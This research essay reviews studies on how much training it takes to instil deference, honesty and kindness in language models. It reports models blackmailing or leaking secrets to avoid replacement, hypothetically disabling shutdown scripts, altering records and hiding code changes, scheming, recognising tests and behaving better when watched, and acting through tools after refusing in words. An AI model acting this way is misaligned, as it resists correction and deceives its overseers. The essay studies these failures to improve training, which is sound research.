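Researchers can sometimes make a training set more like the test without changing what users ask. Kutasov and colleagues started with reinforcement-learning environments in which a user made a harmful request or tried to get around the model's safety training. They kept the user's message and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts (the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts). The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was still talking to the model.

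Mixing these environments with the plain chats made behavior in the agent scenarios improve faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misalignment substantial in their introduction but the improvement small, though significant, in their results. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts, so the variety of instructions may account for most of the improvement.

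Other research gives good reason to think that access to tools affects how models behave. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools under identical prompts and policies. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them once they had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models and found that they sometimes refused a harmful request in words while attempting the forbidden action with a tool. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt stressed safety.

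A chat test could overstate a model's deference. A model may answer yes when asked whether it would accept shutdown, then disable the shutdown script when it has a tool that can do so. Chat tests measure kindness more accurately, because a kind reply is often the whole behavior. A comparison of the two dispositions based only on chat will probably favor deference.

### When the model recognizes the test

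Training data that closely resemble a test can also teach the model to recognize the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in its blackmail test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5 identified many alignment tests and then behaved unusually well. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier models when researchers suppressed its internal signs of that awareness, so recognition doesn't explain all of its improvement. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on the three scenarios because the model so often remarked that they were tests, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

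For its next model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the test-like scenarios and trained on users' dilemmas instead. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that a preview version mentioned being tested slightly less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that such remarks became more common during training and ended up about as frequent as Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about why a user might be asking something led it to consider testing as one possible reason.

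Removing the training data closest to the test therefore did not stop the model from recognizing tests, but it may have made that recognition have less effect on its behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Opus 4.5, blackmail rose slightly under some versions of the procedure, and the rates of sabotage and framing did not change.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar combination in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, where training cut scheming 30-fold while the models' awareness of their situation increased. In such a case, measured misbehavior may fall partly because the models have become better at recognizing tests. This problem is worse for deference than for honesty, because shutdown orders are rare enough in ordinary use to look suspicious.

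### Making the comparison fairer

One remedy is to use the same prompts for both dispositions. Suppose an operator tells an agent that is moving files to stop, and asks whether it has deleted anything. Stopping shows deference, and admitting to a deletion shows honesty. A researcher could write two answers to each such prompt, one showing each disposition, and train one copy of the model on each set. Both copies would then see the same number of relevant prompts, on the same subjects.

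It is hard to write an answer that shows one disposition and is neutral on the other. If the agent stops but ignores the question about deletions, the example may teach evasiveness. Prompts that involve both dispositions are also unusual, so the result would be weak evidence about honesty in ordinary conversation, where most prompts relevant to honesty occur.

When the prompts have to differ, the researcher can choose test prompts that are equally far from each training set, using a distance like the one Li and colleagues calculated. This would keep the deference test from resembling its training data more closely than the kindness test resembles its own. However, the distance relies on a single average for each training set, which describes a varied dataset poorly. If a set is half medical questions and half legal ones, its average lies between the two, so a medical test prompt may appear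 distant even though it closely resembles thousands of training examples. Li and colleagues also found that this distance did not predict how misalignment would change when they paraphrased prompts or added random tokens to them.

Reweighting by the relevant share instead estimates how much a training set would change a model's behavior in actual use. In the invented example, raising honesty from 90% to 95% would prevent 20,000 dishonest answers per million ordinary prompts, while raising acceptance of shutdown from 20% to 90% would prevent only 700 refusals. But one refused shutdown could do far more harm than thousands of small lies, so these counts alone don't justify devoting nearly all of the training to honesty. The weights also have to include how much harm each failure does, and nobody has good estimates of that.

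Reweighting the training data is riskier. Giving each of the ten shutdown examples 400 times its usual weight makes their total influence similar to that of 4,000 examples, but they still cover only ten situations. The model may memorize these examples, as it might if the researcher repeated each one 400 times.

The most useful remedy is probably to test each disposition on several sets of prompts at different distances from the training data, and to draw a separate curve for each set. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses one test of misalignment that resembles its training data and six that do not. For deference, the closest set could contain new shutdown orders in the familiar format. A more distant set could contain corrections to a plan, and the most distant could give the model a chance to hide a mistake from its supervisor. If deference needs 100 examples on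 the closest set and 10,000 on the most distant, while kindness needs about 1,000 on every set, which disposition is easier to train depends on the kind of prompt the developer needs it for.

Even a good set of tests needs to be replaced regularly. After Claude's blackmail rate had fallen, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding code changes in other simulated workplaces. Old tests can also become too easy to measure anything. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran published blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios on four recent models to test whether a new prompting method reduced harmful actions. The models took none in 48 runs, with or without the method. A true rate of up to about 6% could produce that result, so the scenarios could not have shown whether the method worked.

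## Traits that are harder to specify

Training examples can cover the right kinds of prompts and still leave open which disposition they teach. Suppose a researcher writes 300 conversations in which an operator tells the model to stop and it stops. A model that defers to its operator would behave this way, but so would a model that obeys anybody who gives a firm order, or one that does what it thinks best and agrees each time that it should stop. Another 3,000 conversations of the same kind would not show which disposition the model is learning, because they too fit all three.

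For an ideal learner choosing between two dispositions, A and B,

log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + Σᵢ ln(P(exampleᵢ | A) / P(exampleᵢ | B)).

An example that is equally likely under A and B has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. Only separating examples, on which A and B call for different answers, change the result. For deference, a separating example might show a stranger ordering the model to stop and the model continuing its operator's task. Language models are not ideal learners, but the formula shows how earlier training could determine which of two dispositions a model learns when the fine-tuning examples fit both equally well.

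### Two lessons from the same cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things or for American things. Before fine-tuning, they trained each copy on documents instead of conversations, a step called midtraining. One copy's documents explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by pro-American values.

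After identical fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six models, with mixed results. The paper calculated how much more the documents changed a model's values when the cheese conversations followed than when they didn't. For Llama, the difference was 16 percentage points for pro-American values but about −4 points, within the noise, for affordability. Across the six models and two values, the difference was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases and borderline in one. In three models, the documents alone produced stronger pro-American views than the documents and cheese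 conversations together.

Baines and colleagues trained each model with one seed and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so their study is only moderate evidence against the first result. It suggests that documents often change a model's values directly, whether or not ambiguous examples follow.

### Whether reading counts toward the dose

Li and colleagues also used midtraining to try to instill a trait close to deference. They wrote a specification of how a model should think about its own survival, including why fear of termination can distort its judgment, and generated documents discussing the specification. In the test, the model managed a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger.

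Qwen2.5-32B took such harmful actions 68% of the time before this training. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning lowered the rate to 48%, and midtraining followed by fine-tuning lowered it to 5%. For Qwen3-32B, the three rates were 54%, 14% and 7%.

Li and colleagues then kept midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The midtrained models did better at every size. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach comparable results. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less when the examples contained no reasoning and 10 times less when they did. With reasoning, however, Qwen3 without midtraining caught up at the largest sizes, where both versions almost never misbehaved and the test could no longer distinguish them. These ratios are rough because each curve comes from a single training seed.

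The ratios also leave out the 41 million tokens of midtraining text. If 1,250 examples after midtraining do as well as 50,000 without it, midtraining replaces 48,750 examples, using about 840 tokens for each. Counting all the text, midtraining would then be more efficient only if the fine-tuning examples averaged more than 840 tokens.

A developer working out a budget should count the documents, though one set can cover every disposition in a specification. A researcher comparing deference with kindness should report documents and examples separately, and use the same amount of midtraining for both.

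Adjusting for the starting rate would not correct for unequal midtraining. Midtraining and fine-tuning together achieved far more than either did alone, so two models could start at similar rates and still need very different numbers of examples. Pretraining data may matter in the same way. It probably contains much more about honesty than about an operator's right to shut down an AI, so a few examples of honesty may be easier for a base model to interpret.

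### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues compared three specifications that shared five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third added enough subrules to match the second in length. The midtraining and fine-tuning data for all three contained the same number of tokens.

Adding either subrules or reasons to the rules reduced misalignment in the email test, but reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful action. With rules alone, Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases and Qwen3 in 6%. Subrules cut the rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons cut them to 2% and 0%. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training answers worked better when they explained Claude's ethical reasoning.

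A deference dataset and a values dataset should either both include reasons or both omit them. A writer might naturally present deference as rules ("stop when the operator tells you to") and values as reasons. If the values dataset then needed fewer examples, the cause might be the explanations rather than the values.

### Two percent of contradicting examples

For their main experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter, which assigns crews by skill, specialty and recent workload, or maximize profit by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained some copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about charter-following dispatchers. They trained others on documents about profit-maximizing dispatchers, and control copies on general text only. Each copy in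 the first two groups trained on 190 million tokens of dispatcher documents, counting four passes through the same set.

All the copies then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. In some versions, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of these assignments, or 2%, with separating examples. The test used voyages on which the two motives favored different crews. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of choices that followed the charter and the second is the percentage that went to the cheapest crew. The rest went to other crews or were unreadable.

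| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favor the cheapest crew | 2% favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| General text | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined which motive the model adopted. But 164 contradicting examples cut how often the charter-trained model chose the charter's crew from 90% to 13%, 8 points above the control. Baines and colleagues write that the preference reversed in both directions, but their results show a full reversal only in the charter-trained model. The profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's (46% against 38%), and much more often than the control did (9%).

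The reversal is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and only the 164 distinguished between them. Suppose that when the motives conflict, a charter-follower would choose the cheaper crew by mistake once in 100 times, and a profit-seeker would choose it 99 times in 100. For an ideal learner, each contradicting example would multiply the odds of the profit motive by 99, and three would multiply them by almost a million. The result is still a practical worry, because a real training set could easily contain 164 examples that reward the wrong motive.

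More midtraining helped with ambiguous examples but made little difference with contradicting ones. Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 18% of the time after 1 million tokens of charter documents, 39% after 5 million, 49% after 19 million and 65% after 50 million, while its controls stayed between 18% and 29%. With 2% contradicting examples, the rate was 7% to 9% regardless of the amount of midtraining. Increasing GLM's midtraining from 190 million tokens to 1 billion raised its rate with contradicting examples only from 13% to 17%. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

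About half of the documents contained worked cases, in which a dispatcher applied the rules to particular crews. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 37% of the time instead of 65%. The control followed it 22% of the time, so descriptions alone produced about a third of the gain. Based on average document length, the 50-million-token set contained roughly 6,000 worked cases. A count of fine-tuning examples would leave these out, which is another reason to include midtraining in the dose.

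Describing a rule without demonstrating it in fine-tuning also had a limited effect. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples clearly favored the charter but never depended on two of its seven clauses. GLM followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it had not.

Talking to the models would not have revealed the reversal, because charter-trained models with and without the contradicting examples knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they put rules before profit.

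Midtraining did better in the email test. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones, written by a language model, that contradicted Li and colleagues' specification. When 2% of the answers were contradictory, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. The midtrained model returned to the original model's rate of 67% only when 20% of the answers were contradictory, and Qwen3 did so at 80%. In the 2% case, the remaining examples showed the intended behavior instead of fitting both motives, which may explain why midtraining worked better here.

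### Measuring specification difficulty

One way to measure how hard a trait is to specify is to see how well people agree about it. A researcher could give several judges the same written description and the same new cases, and count how often they agree on the right answer. Some agreement happens by chance, so the usual statistic is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

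If two judges agree on 90% of the answers and each labels 80% of them deferential, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and κ is 0.69. The shipping charter would score close to 1, because it picks out exactly one crew whenever any crew qualifies. "Be kind" would score lower, at least on cases where a kind answer and an honest answer conflict.

Automated experiments could often collect data on judges' agreement with little extra work. Baines and colleagues had a judge vote three times on each contradictory answer and kept 9,199 of 9,963. Those figures give a pass rate, but counting the split votes would measure the judge's consistency. Judges built on the same model may also misinterpret the description in the same way, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that they applied it as its author intended.

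Another measure, the length of the written specification, is easy to calculate but misleading. The charter is a few hundred words longer than "be kind", even though it leaves nothing to interpretation and "be kind" leaves almost everything. Li and colleagues' specifications with reasons and with subrules were equally long, yet Qwen2.5 misused its rules six times as often with one as with the other. The necessary length also depends on what the reader already knows.

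Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a measure that takes the reader into account. A task T consists of the possible prompts and answers, how often each prompt occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. If θ stands for a model's parameters and δ for a target score, the complexity of the task given the model is

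C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program can be a prompt, a set of training examples or a small adapter, together with the code to apply it. The model and standard software libraries don't count toward the program's length, so the length consists mainly of information the model lacks. Training examples count in compressed form. An example to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so examples the model could have predicted add little to the length.

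Researchers can calculate only upper bounds on this complexity. If a 4,000-bit program works, the complexity is at most 4,000 bits. To prove that it is exactly 4,000, they would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general method for determining what all those programs do, or even which of them finish running.

The bounds can still be very low. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for Olmo3-32B to solve 72.2% of a set of school math problems, while the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take such results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

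The study covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it did not measure any disposition. A researcher could apply the method to deference by collecting prompts with corrections and shutdown orders, some from people entitled to give them and some from strangers. The target might be for the model to follow 90% of the legitimate ones and at most 5% of the others. The researcher would then search for the shortest prompt, example set or adapter that reaches this target, and do the same for kindness.

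A bound of 4,000 bits for deference and 8,000 for kindness might only mean that the researcher searched harder for a short deference program. The measure also does not count the scoring rule, so if the judge needs three pages of instructions to recognize kindness, the measure misses much of the difficulty of specifying it.

Counting separating examples would measure ambiguity more directly. A researcher could start with a fixed set of ambiguous examples, add 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 separating ones, and record how many it takes for the model to adopt the intended disposition. In the shipping experiment, 164 were enough to push the control model strongly toward either motive, and fewer might have worked. The researcher has to think of the rival dispositions first, though, and a trait such as kindness may have rivals that nobody has thought of.

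### A trait defined by a formula

Some traits leave no doubt about what counts as success. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained models to sound conversational. They counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

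Training on 100 examples raised the share of conversational answers from 29% to 91% for GPT-4o mini and from 46% to 90% for GPT-4.1 mini. The study's sponsor, Restack, sells software for deploying customized models, but the detailed results also include much less favorable figures. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share after 100 examples ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on the training settings.

In one pair of runs that differed only in learning rate, the model trained at the higher rate gave conversational answers 92% of the time after 100 examples, while the one trained at the lower rate needed 1,000 examples to reach 91%. Both runs used the same definition of success. A tenfold difference in the number of examples needed for deference and kindness would therefore be weak evidence of how hard each is to specify, unless the researcher had tuned the settings for both.

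A formula also may not measure the intended trait. A model that wrote only four-word sentences of one-syllable words would score 118 without sounding natural. Marquardt and Brule limited this problem by training on rewritten answers that sounded like speech and checking that the content stayed close to the expected answers.

### The dispute over deference

Researchers disagree about whether deference is a simple trait. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) argues that corrigibility, a broad form of deference, is a single concept from which obedience, transparency, caution and willingness to be shut down or modified follow. Harms therefore expects that models can imitate it fairly well with existing methods, at least in familiar settings. Harms also suggests that flaws in corrigibility may be self-correcting, because an almost corrigible AI would help its developers make it more corrigible, whereas an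 AI with slightly wrong values would try to protect those values.

In a related argument from 2017, alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an AI needs only a rough idea of a person's preferences to predict that the person wants it to turn off when they press the off button and doesn't want it to lie. Even if that idea is partly wrong, the AI can predict that the person would want the errors fixed. Christiano therefore expects deference to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences, while Harms thinks developers have to aim for it directly. Seth Herd favors instruction-following, which is similar to deference, because people could then tell the AI to explain itself or accept a correction without first specifying all their values.

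Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think deference conflicts with the pursuit of goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains that if an AI has a specific goal, letting people change it would disrupt that goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* also says that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes, but proposes a way to build goals under which an AI would accept them. The training signal scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates, so the AI gains nothing by resisting.

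*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five requirements for a corrigible agent that Soares and colleagues listed in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not try to get the button pressed, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can tamper with its reward and some disasters earn positive reward. Nayebi instead uses five separate scores in strict order of priority, with deference first and usefulness last.

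This proof is about an ideal agent that maximizes its total reward. A chat model fine-tuned on 300 examples may be nothing like that, so it could easily learn to accept shutdown without contradicting the proof. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weak might behave in unforeseen ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. He also objects that predicting what an overseer wants may seem easy only to humans.

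In *0. CAST*, Harms acknowledges that pressure against corrigibility might make an almost corrigible AI less so over time, and that it is unclear whether this pressure or the AI's tendency to correct itself would win. He later added that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had failed and that the idea of a self-correcting trait also had flaws.

Others think good deference depends on knowing what people value. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that asks people before carrying out a drastic plan and lets them reprogram it because it accepts that it was probably flawed. To know which plans to ask about, it needs some idea of what people would mind. An assistant would be useless if it asked before deleting every temporary file, but it should ask before deleting the only copy of somebody's thesis.

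An AI that defers only because it is unsure what people want may also stop deferring once it has learned everything it can about their wishes, even if it has misunderstood them. This problem is called "fully updated deference". Nayebi shows that deferring and doing good are logically independent. In a simple one-step game, some agents defer and cause harm on average, while others do good without deferring. This result doesn't settle how much an AI needs to know about values to defer well.

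### What learning curves could test

If Harms is right that one simple concept underlies corrigibility, training on one part of it should improve the others. A researcher could train models only to accept shutdown and plot separately how transparency, accepting modification and not manipulating the operator change with the number of training examples. If all four behaviors improved after similar numbers of examples, that would support a single concept. If models learned to accept shutdown after 100 examples but were no less manipulative after 10,000, corrigibility would look more like a collection of separate traits. Avoiding manipulation is an especially useful test because Harms considers it the hard part of corrigibility.

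An ordinary learning curve can't show whether deference corrects itself, because fine-tuning changes a model's parameters whether or not the model cooperates. A researcher could instead train a model until it defers on 60% of prompts, ask it to write or select the training data for its successor, and repeat this for several generations. If deference rose without instructions to increase it, that would support Harms's optimistic prediction.

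Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that deference gets harder to instill as a model pursues goals more persistently, so they would have little reason to change their minds if a chat model learned deference from 50 examples. A researcher could test this by giving copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks, then measuring how many examples each copy needs to learn deference. If the number rose from 50 to 5,000 as the models became more persistent, that would support their argument, but if it stayed near 50, that would count against it, at least for models of that ability.

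To test whether deference depends on values, the researcher could first train one copy of the model on examples of good values and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then train both on the deference examples. The values training might not change how many examples the model needs to learn to follow plain shutdown orders, but might greatly reduce how many it needs to learn when to ask permission. Both sides would then be partly right, and a developer would need to know which kind of deference a low example count referred to.

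## Experiments that compare several traits

To compare deference with honesty fairly, researchers would train separate copies of one model for each trait under the same conditions. Two large studies from 2026 did nearly this with other sets of traits, although neither was designed to find which traits are easiest to train.

### Sixty-six values at one dose

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a model for each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each value, another language model wrote 5,000 prompts with answers that put that value first. Every copy was trained on its examples once, with the same batch size and learning rate. Liu and colleagues did this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3.

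They also trained copies with DPO, using 4,000 pairs of answers per value from six public preference datasets. Only 49 of the values had enough pairs, so the DPO results leave out values that seldom come up in those datasets.

The tests used generated scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a gardener in a hurry demands a yes or no on pruning roses before a frost, so a confident answer competes with advice to check with local experts. There were about 11,000 scenarios, roughly 340 for each value. A judge model rated how well each answer fit the value, and the score was the share of the gap closed. For a value that got weaker, the score was the share of its starting rate that it lost.

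Across the four models and two training methods, training closed an average of 26% to 42% of the gap on the targeted value. For Qwen 3 8B after DPO, the average was 33%, or 17 percentage points. The other values also moved up or down by an average of 18%, so the side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect.

Liu and colleagues present the individual values as heatmaps, where redder cells mark stronger effects. A ranking from these maps would apply only to the one dose they tested, and a smaller dose could reverse it, as with the invented traits A and C. They have released their code and data. Testing four smaller doses for all 66 values would take 264 more supervised runs per base model.

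The side effects followed much the same pattern in every model. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 between models trained by the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between models trained by supervised fine-tuning and those trained by DPO, even when both started from the same base model. All four models trained on the same examples for each value, so the similarity may come from the datasets as much as from the values. Training on a second set of examples by a different writer would help separate the two.

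Chance also affects the measured side effects. *may research note* describes a pilot study with nine rules of conduct, three of them about honesty. Repeating the DPO experiment with the prompts split differently into training and test sets gave side effects that had a correlation of at most about 0.8 with the original ones.

The 66 values include many kinds of honesty, such as giving frank feedback on creative work and admitting to withholding information, but fewer kinds of deference. Liu and colleagues kept only values that a judge could recognize in a single exchange without tools or special operator instructions, which excludes accepting shutdown in the middle of a task. The nearest values are complying with the established order of instructions and following current guidance instead of guessing at future wishes. A model could do both in a chat and still resist shutdown during a task.

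### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten common failures. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, built the data and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark, so it scored zero if any benchmark didn't improve.

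The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, and the typical size of their training sets differed almost tenfold between failures:

| Failure | Model trained | Median number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 300 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 350 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 430–470 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 430–470 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 430–470 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 900 |
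| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,000 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,490 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 2,010 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 |

These figures are the amounts the agents chose to use, which may be far more or less than each failure required. The models also differ, because Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room to improve on each failure. Even when the model is the same, the training methods differ between failures. The agents trained Llama-3.2-3B on about six times as many examples for hallucination as for power seeking, but 95% of the methods for power seeking used preference optimization, and the agents favored different methods for the other failures.

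For seven of the ten failures, the correlation between training set size and score was between −0.12 and 0.11, which suggests that a shortage of data was not holding the methods back. Power seeking was the clearest exception, with a correlation of 0.64. Its lowest-scoring tenth of methods averaged 286 training examples and its highest-scoring tenth averaged 530. Hallucination had a similar correlation, but the two averages were nearly equal, at 2,730 and 2,845. Reward hacking had a correlation of 0.44, based on only 34 methods.

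Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a scaling experiment, because the better methods differed in other ways. Agents working on the same failure also shared code and results, so their training sets tended to be similar in size. A flat relation over such a narrow range doesn't show that a tenth of the data would have worked.

The training method made a large difference. On sycophancy, the best result closed 6.0% of the gap when Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, compared with 26.4% when the agents could use any method. No supervised method closed 20% of the gap, so we can't tell from these runs how many supervised examples that would take. However, Chen and colleagues ran each restriction only once.

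In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once, which allows traits to be compared within one model. The best version that met all the requirements closed 23% of the gap on deception and 38% on child safety. Another version, which Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests, closed 49% on deception and 31% on child safety. Which trait improved more depended on how the agents trained the model.

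Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint's score on an automated audit of behavior to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. By comparison, the developers of the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

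That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to instill good behavior with little training, but the 2,400 examples came on top of earlier supervised training that already included alignment data. The examples also addressed all ten failures together, so we can't tell how many were needed for honesty. Chen and colleagues picked the winner by its score on the same audit, so that score is probably slightly inflated.

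### Different answers to the same questions

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-9B various habits with 1,000 examples each. Some of the habits were different answers to the same kind of question, which a fair comparison needs. For instance, one copy learned to name the eagle as its favorite animal, and another the cat. All six of these alternative habits reached 100% on the tests, so the experiment can't rank them, though training on far fewer examples might have made that possible.

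The main finding is that training a model to have one trait can also instill a second trait that earlier training linked to the first. Hahm and colleagues first trained the model on documents about a fictional character with two traits, such as a fondness for both owls and acacia trees. The documents alone had little effect on what the model said. But when the researchers then trained it to prefer owls, it also began to name the acacia as its favorite tree. In three such pairs on two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers.

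A link between two traits can also work in only one direction. One character explained science in the style of a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Training the model on the duck's style made it discourage friendships, but training it to discourage friendships never produced the duck's style. If pretraining has linked honesty to deference in this way, training on deference might increase honesty while training on honesty leaves deference unchanged. Experimenters therefore have to test both traits in every trained copy.

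### A design for deference and honesty

Honesty is convenient to compare with deference because a researcher can check answers against facts in the prompt. Deference is supposed to be easier to train than good values in general, and honesty is only one of those values, so the experiment would be a partial test. Each step in the design below removes one confound and leaves another.

| Step | What it removes | What remains |
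|---|---|---|
| Use the same prompts for both traits | Differences in subject, format and relevant share | Prompts that involve both traits are unusual in real use |
| Write a separate target answer for each trait | Teaching both traits with one answer | Ties between the traits from pretraining |
| Match answer length and judge agreement | Unequal token counts and scoring errors | Dropping disputed cases may simplify one trait more than the other |
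| Train toward and away from each trait | The model's existing lean, and changes that any fine-tuning causes | Earlier safety training may resist one direction |
| Add an arbitrary rule as a control | The ease of learning any rule from these prompts | The rule may be harder for the model than it looks |
| Use five doses, each four times the last | Rankings that hold at only one dose | Training steps increase along with examples |
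| Repeat with five seeds and fresh subsets | Luck in a single run | Flaws shared by the whole pool of examples |
| Test near the training prompts and far from them | Credit for memorizing a format | The far test may be farther for one trait |
| Fix the analysis in advance | Choosing a flattering summary afterwards | The chosen summary may still favor one trait |

**Prompts and answers.** Suppose an agent is converting a company's archive by either a fast or a careful method, and its log records which. A message orders it to stop, asks which method it used, and makes clear that the sender hopes it used the other one. The researcher independently varies the method, the sender (the operator or a colleague with no authority over the task) and the time the message arrives (before or after noon). The agent's instructions require it to end every reply with either the date or a task number.

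| Trait | Detail that matters | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Who sent the order | Stop for the operator, continue for the colleague |
| Honesty | The method in the log | Name that method |
| Arbitrary control | When the message arrived | End with the date before noon, the task number after |

For each trait, one detail determines which of two answers is correct, so a model that stops for everybody, or always claims to have been careful, gets half of its test wrong. Every reply has the same three parts, so the datasets are easy to match in length.

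Training on the deference dataset should not change how honest the model is. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model trained on Spanish answers in capital letters learned both to write in Spanish and to use capitals. Similarly, if every deferential answer were honest, the model would learn honesty along with deference, and if every one were dishonest, it would learn to lie. The researcher can instead measure how often the untrained model is honest on these prompts and make the same share of the deferential answers honest. If that share is 50%, half of the deferential answers should name the right method and half the wrong one. In the honesty dataset, the share of deferential answers would match the untrained model's rate of deference.

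Two or more judges then label the answers for each trait without seeing which dataset each answer came from. If the judges agree less often about honesty than about other traits, the researcher can rewrite or remove the disputed prompts until agreement is about equal, and should report how many they removed.

Researchers should look for prompts on which the untrained model follows each rule about half the time, so that the rate has room to rise or fall. Otherwise the starting rates can dominate the result. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares many traits under one training method. Mentions of Trump rose from 0.06% of completions in the comparison model to 78% in the trained one, a gain of about 8.6 in log-odds. A trait that started at 50% would have to pass 99.9% to gain as much. Mentions of some animals became less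 common after training meant to promote them.

Training away from a trait means reversing its rule, so that the agent carries on when the operator tells it to stop, for example, or names the method the sender hopes for. Suppose deference takes 100 examples to rise from 50% to 80% and 400 to fall from 50% to 20%, while honesty takes 200 in each direction. Upward training alone would make deference look twice as easy to train. But the geometric mean of the two counts is 200 for both traits, which suggests that the model already leaned toward deference and that its deference was no easier to change than its honesty. A developer who only wants to train upward still benefits from that lean.

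The control rule provides a check on this step. Its two directions are equally arbitrary, so training the model in either one should take about the same number of examples. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the prompts or the starting rates.

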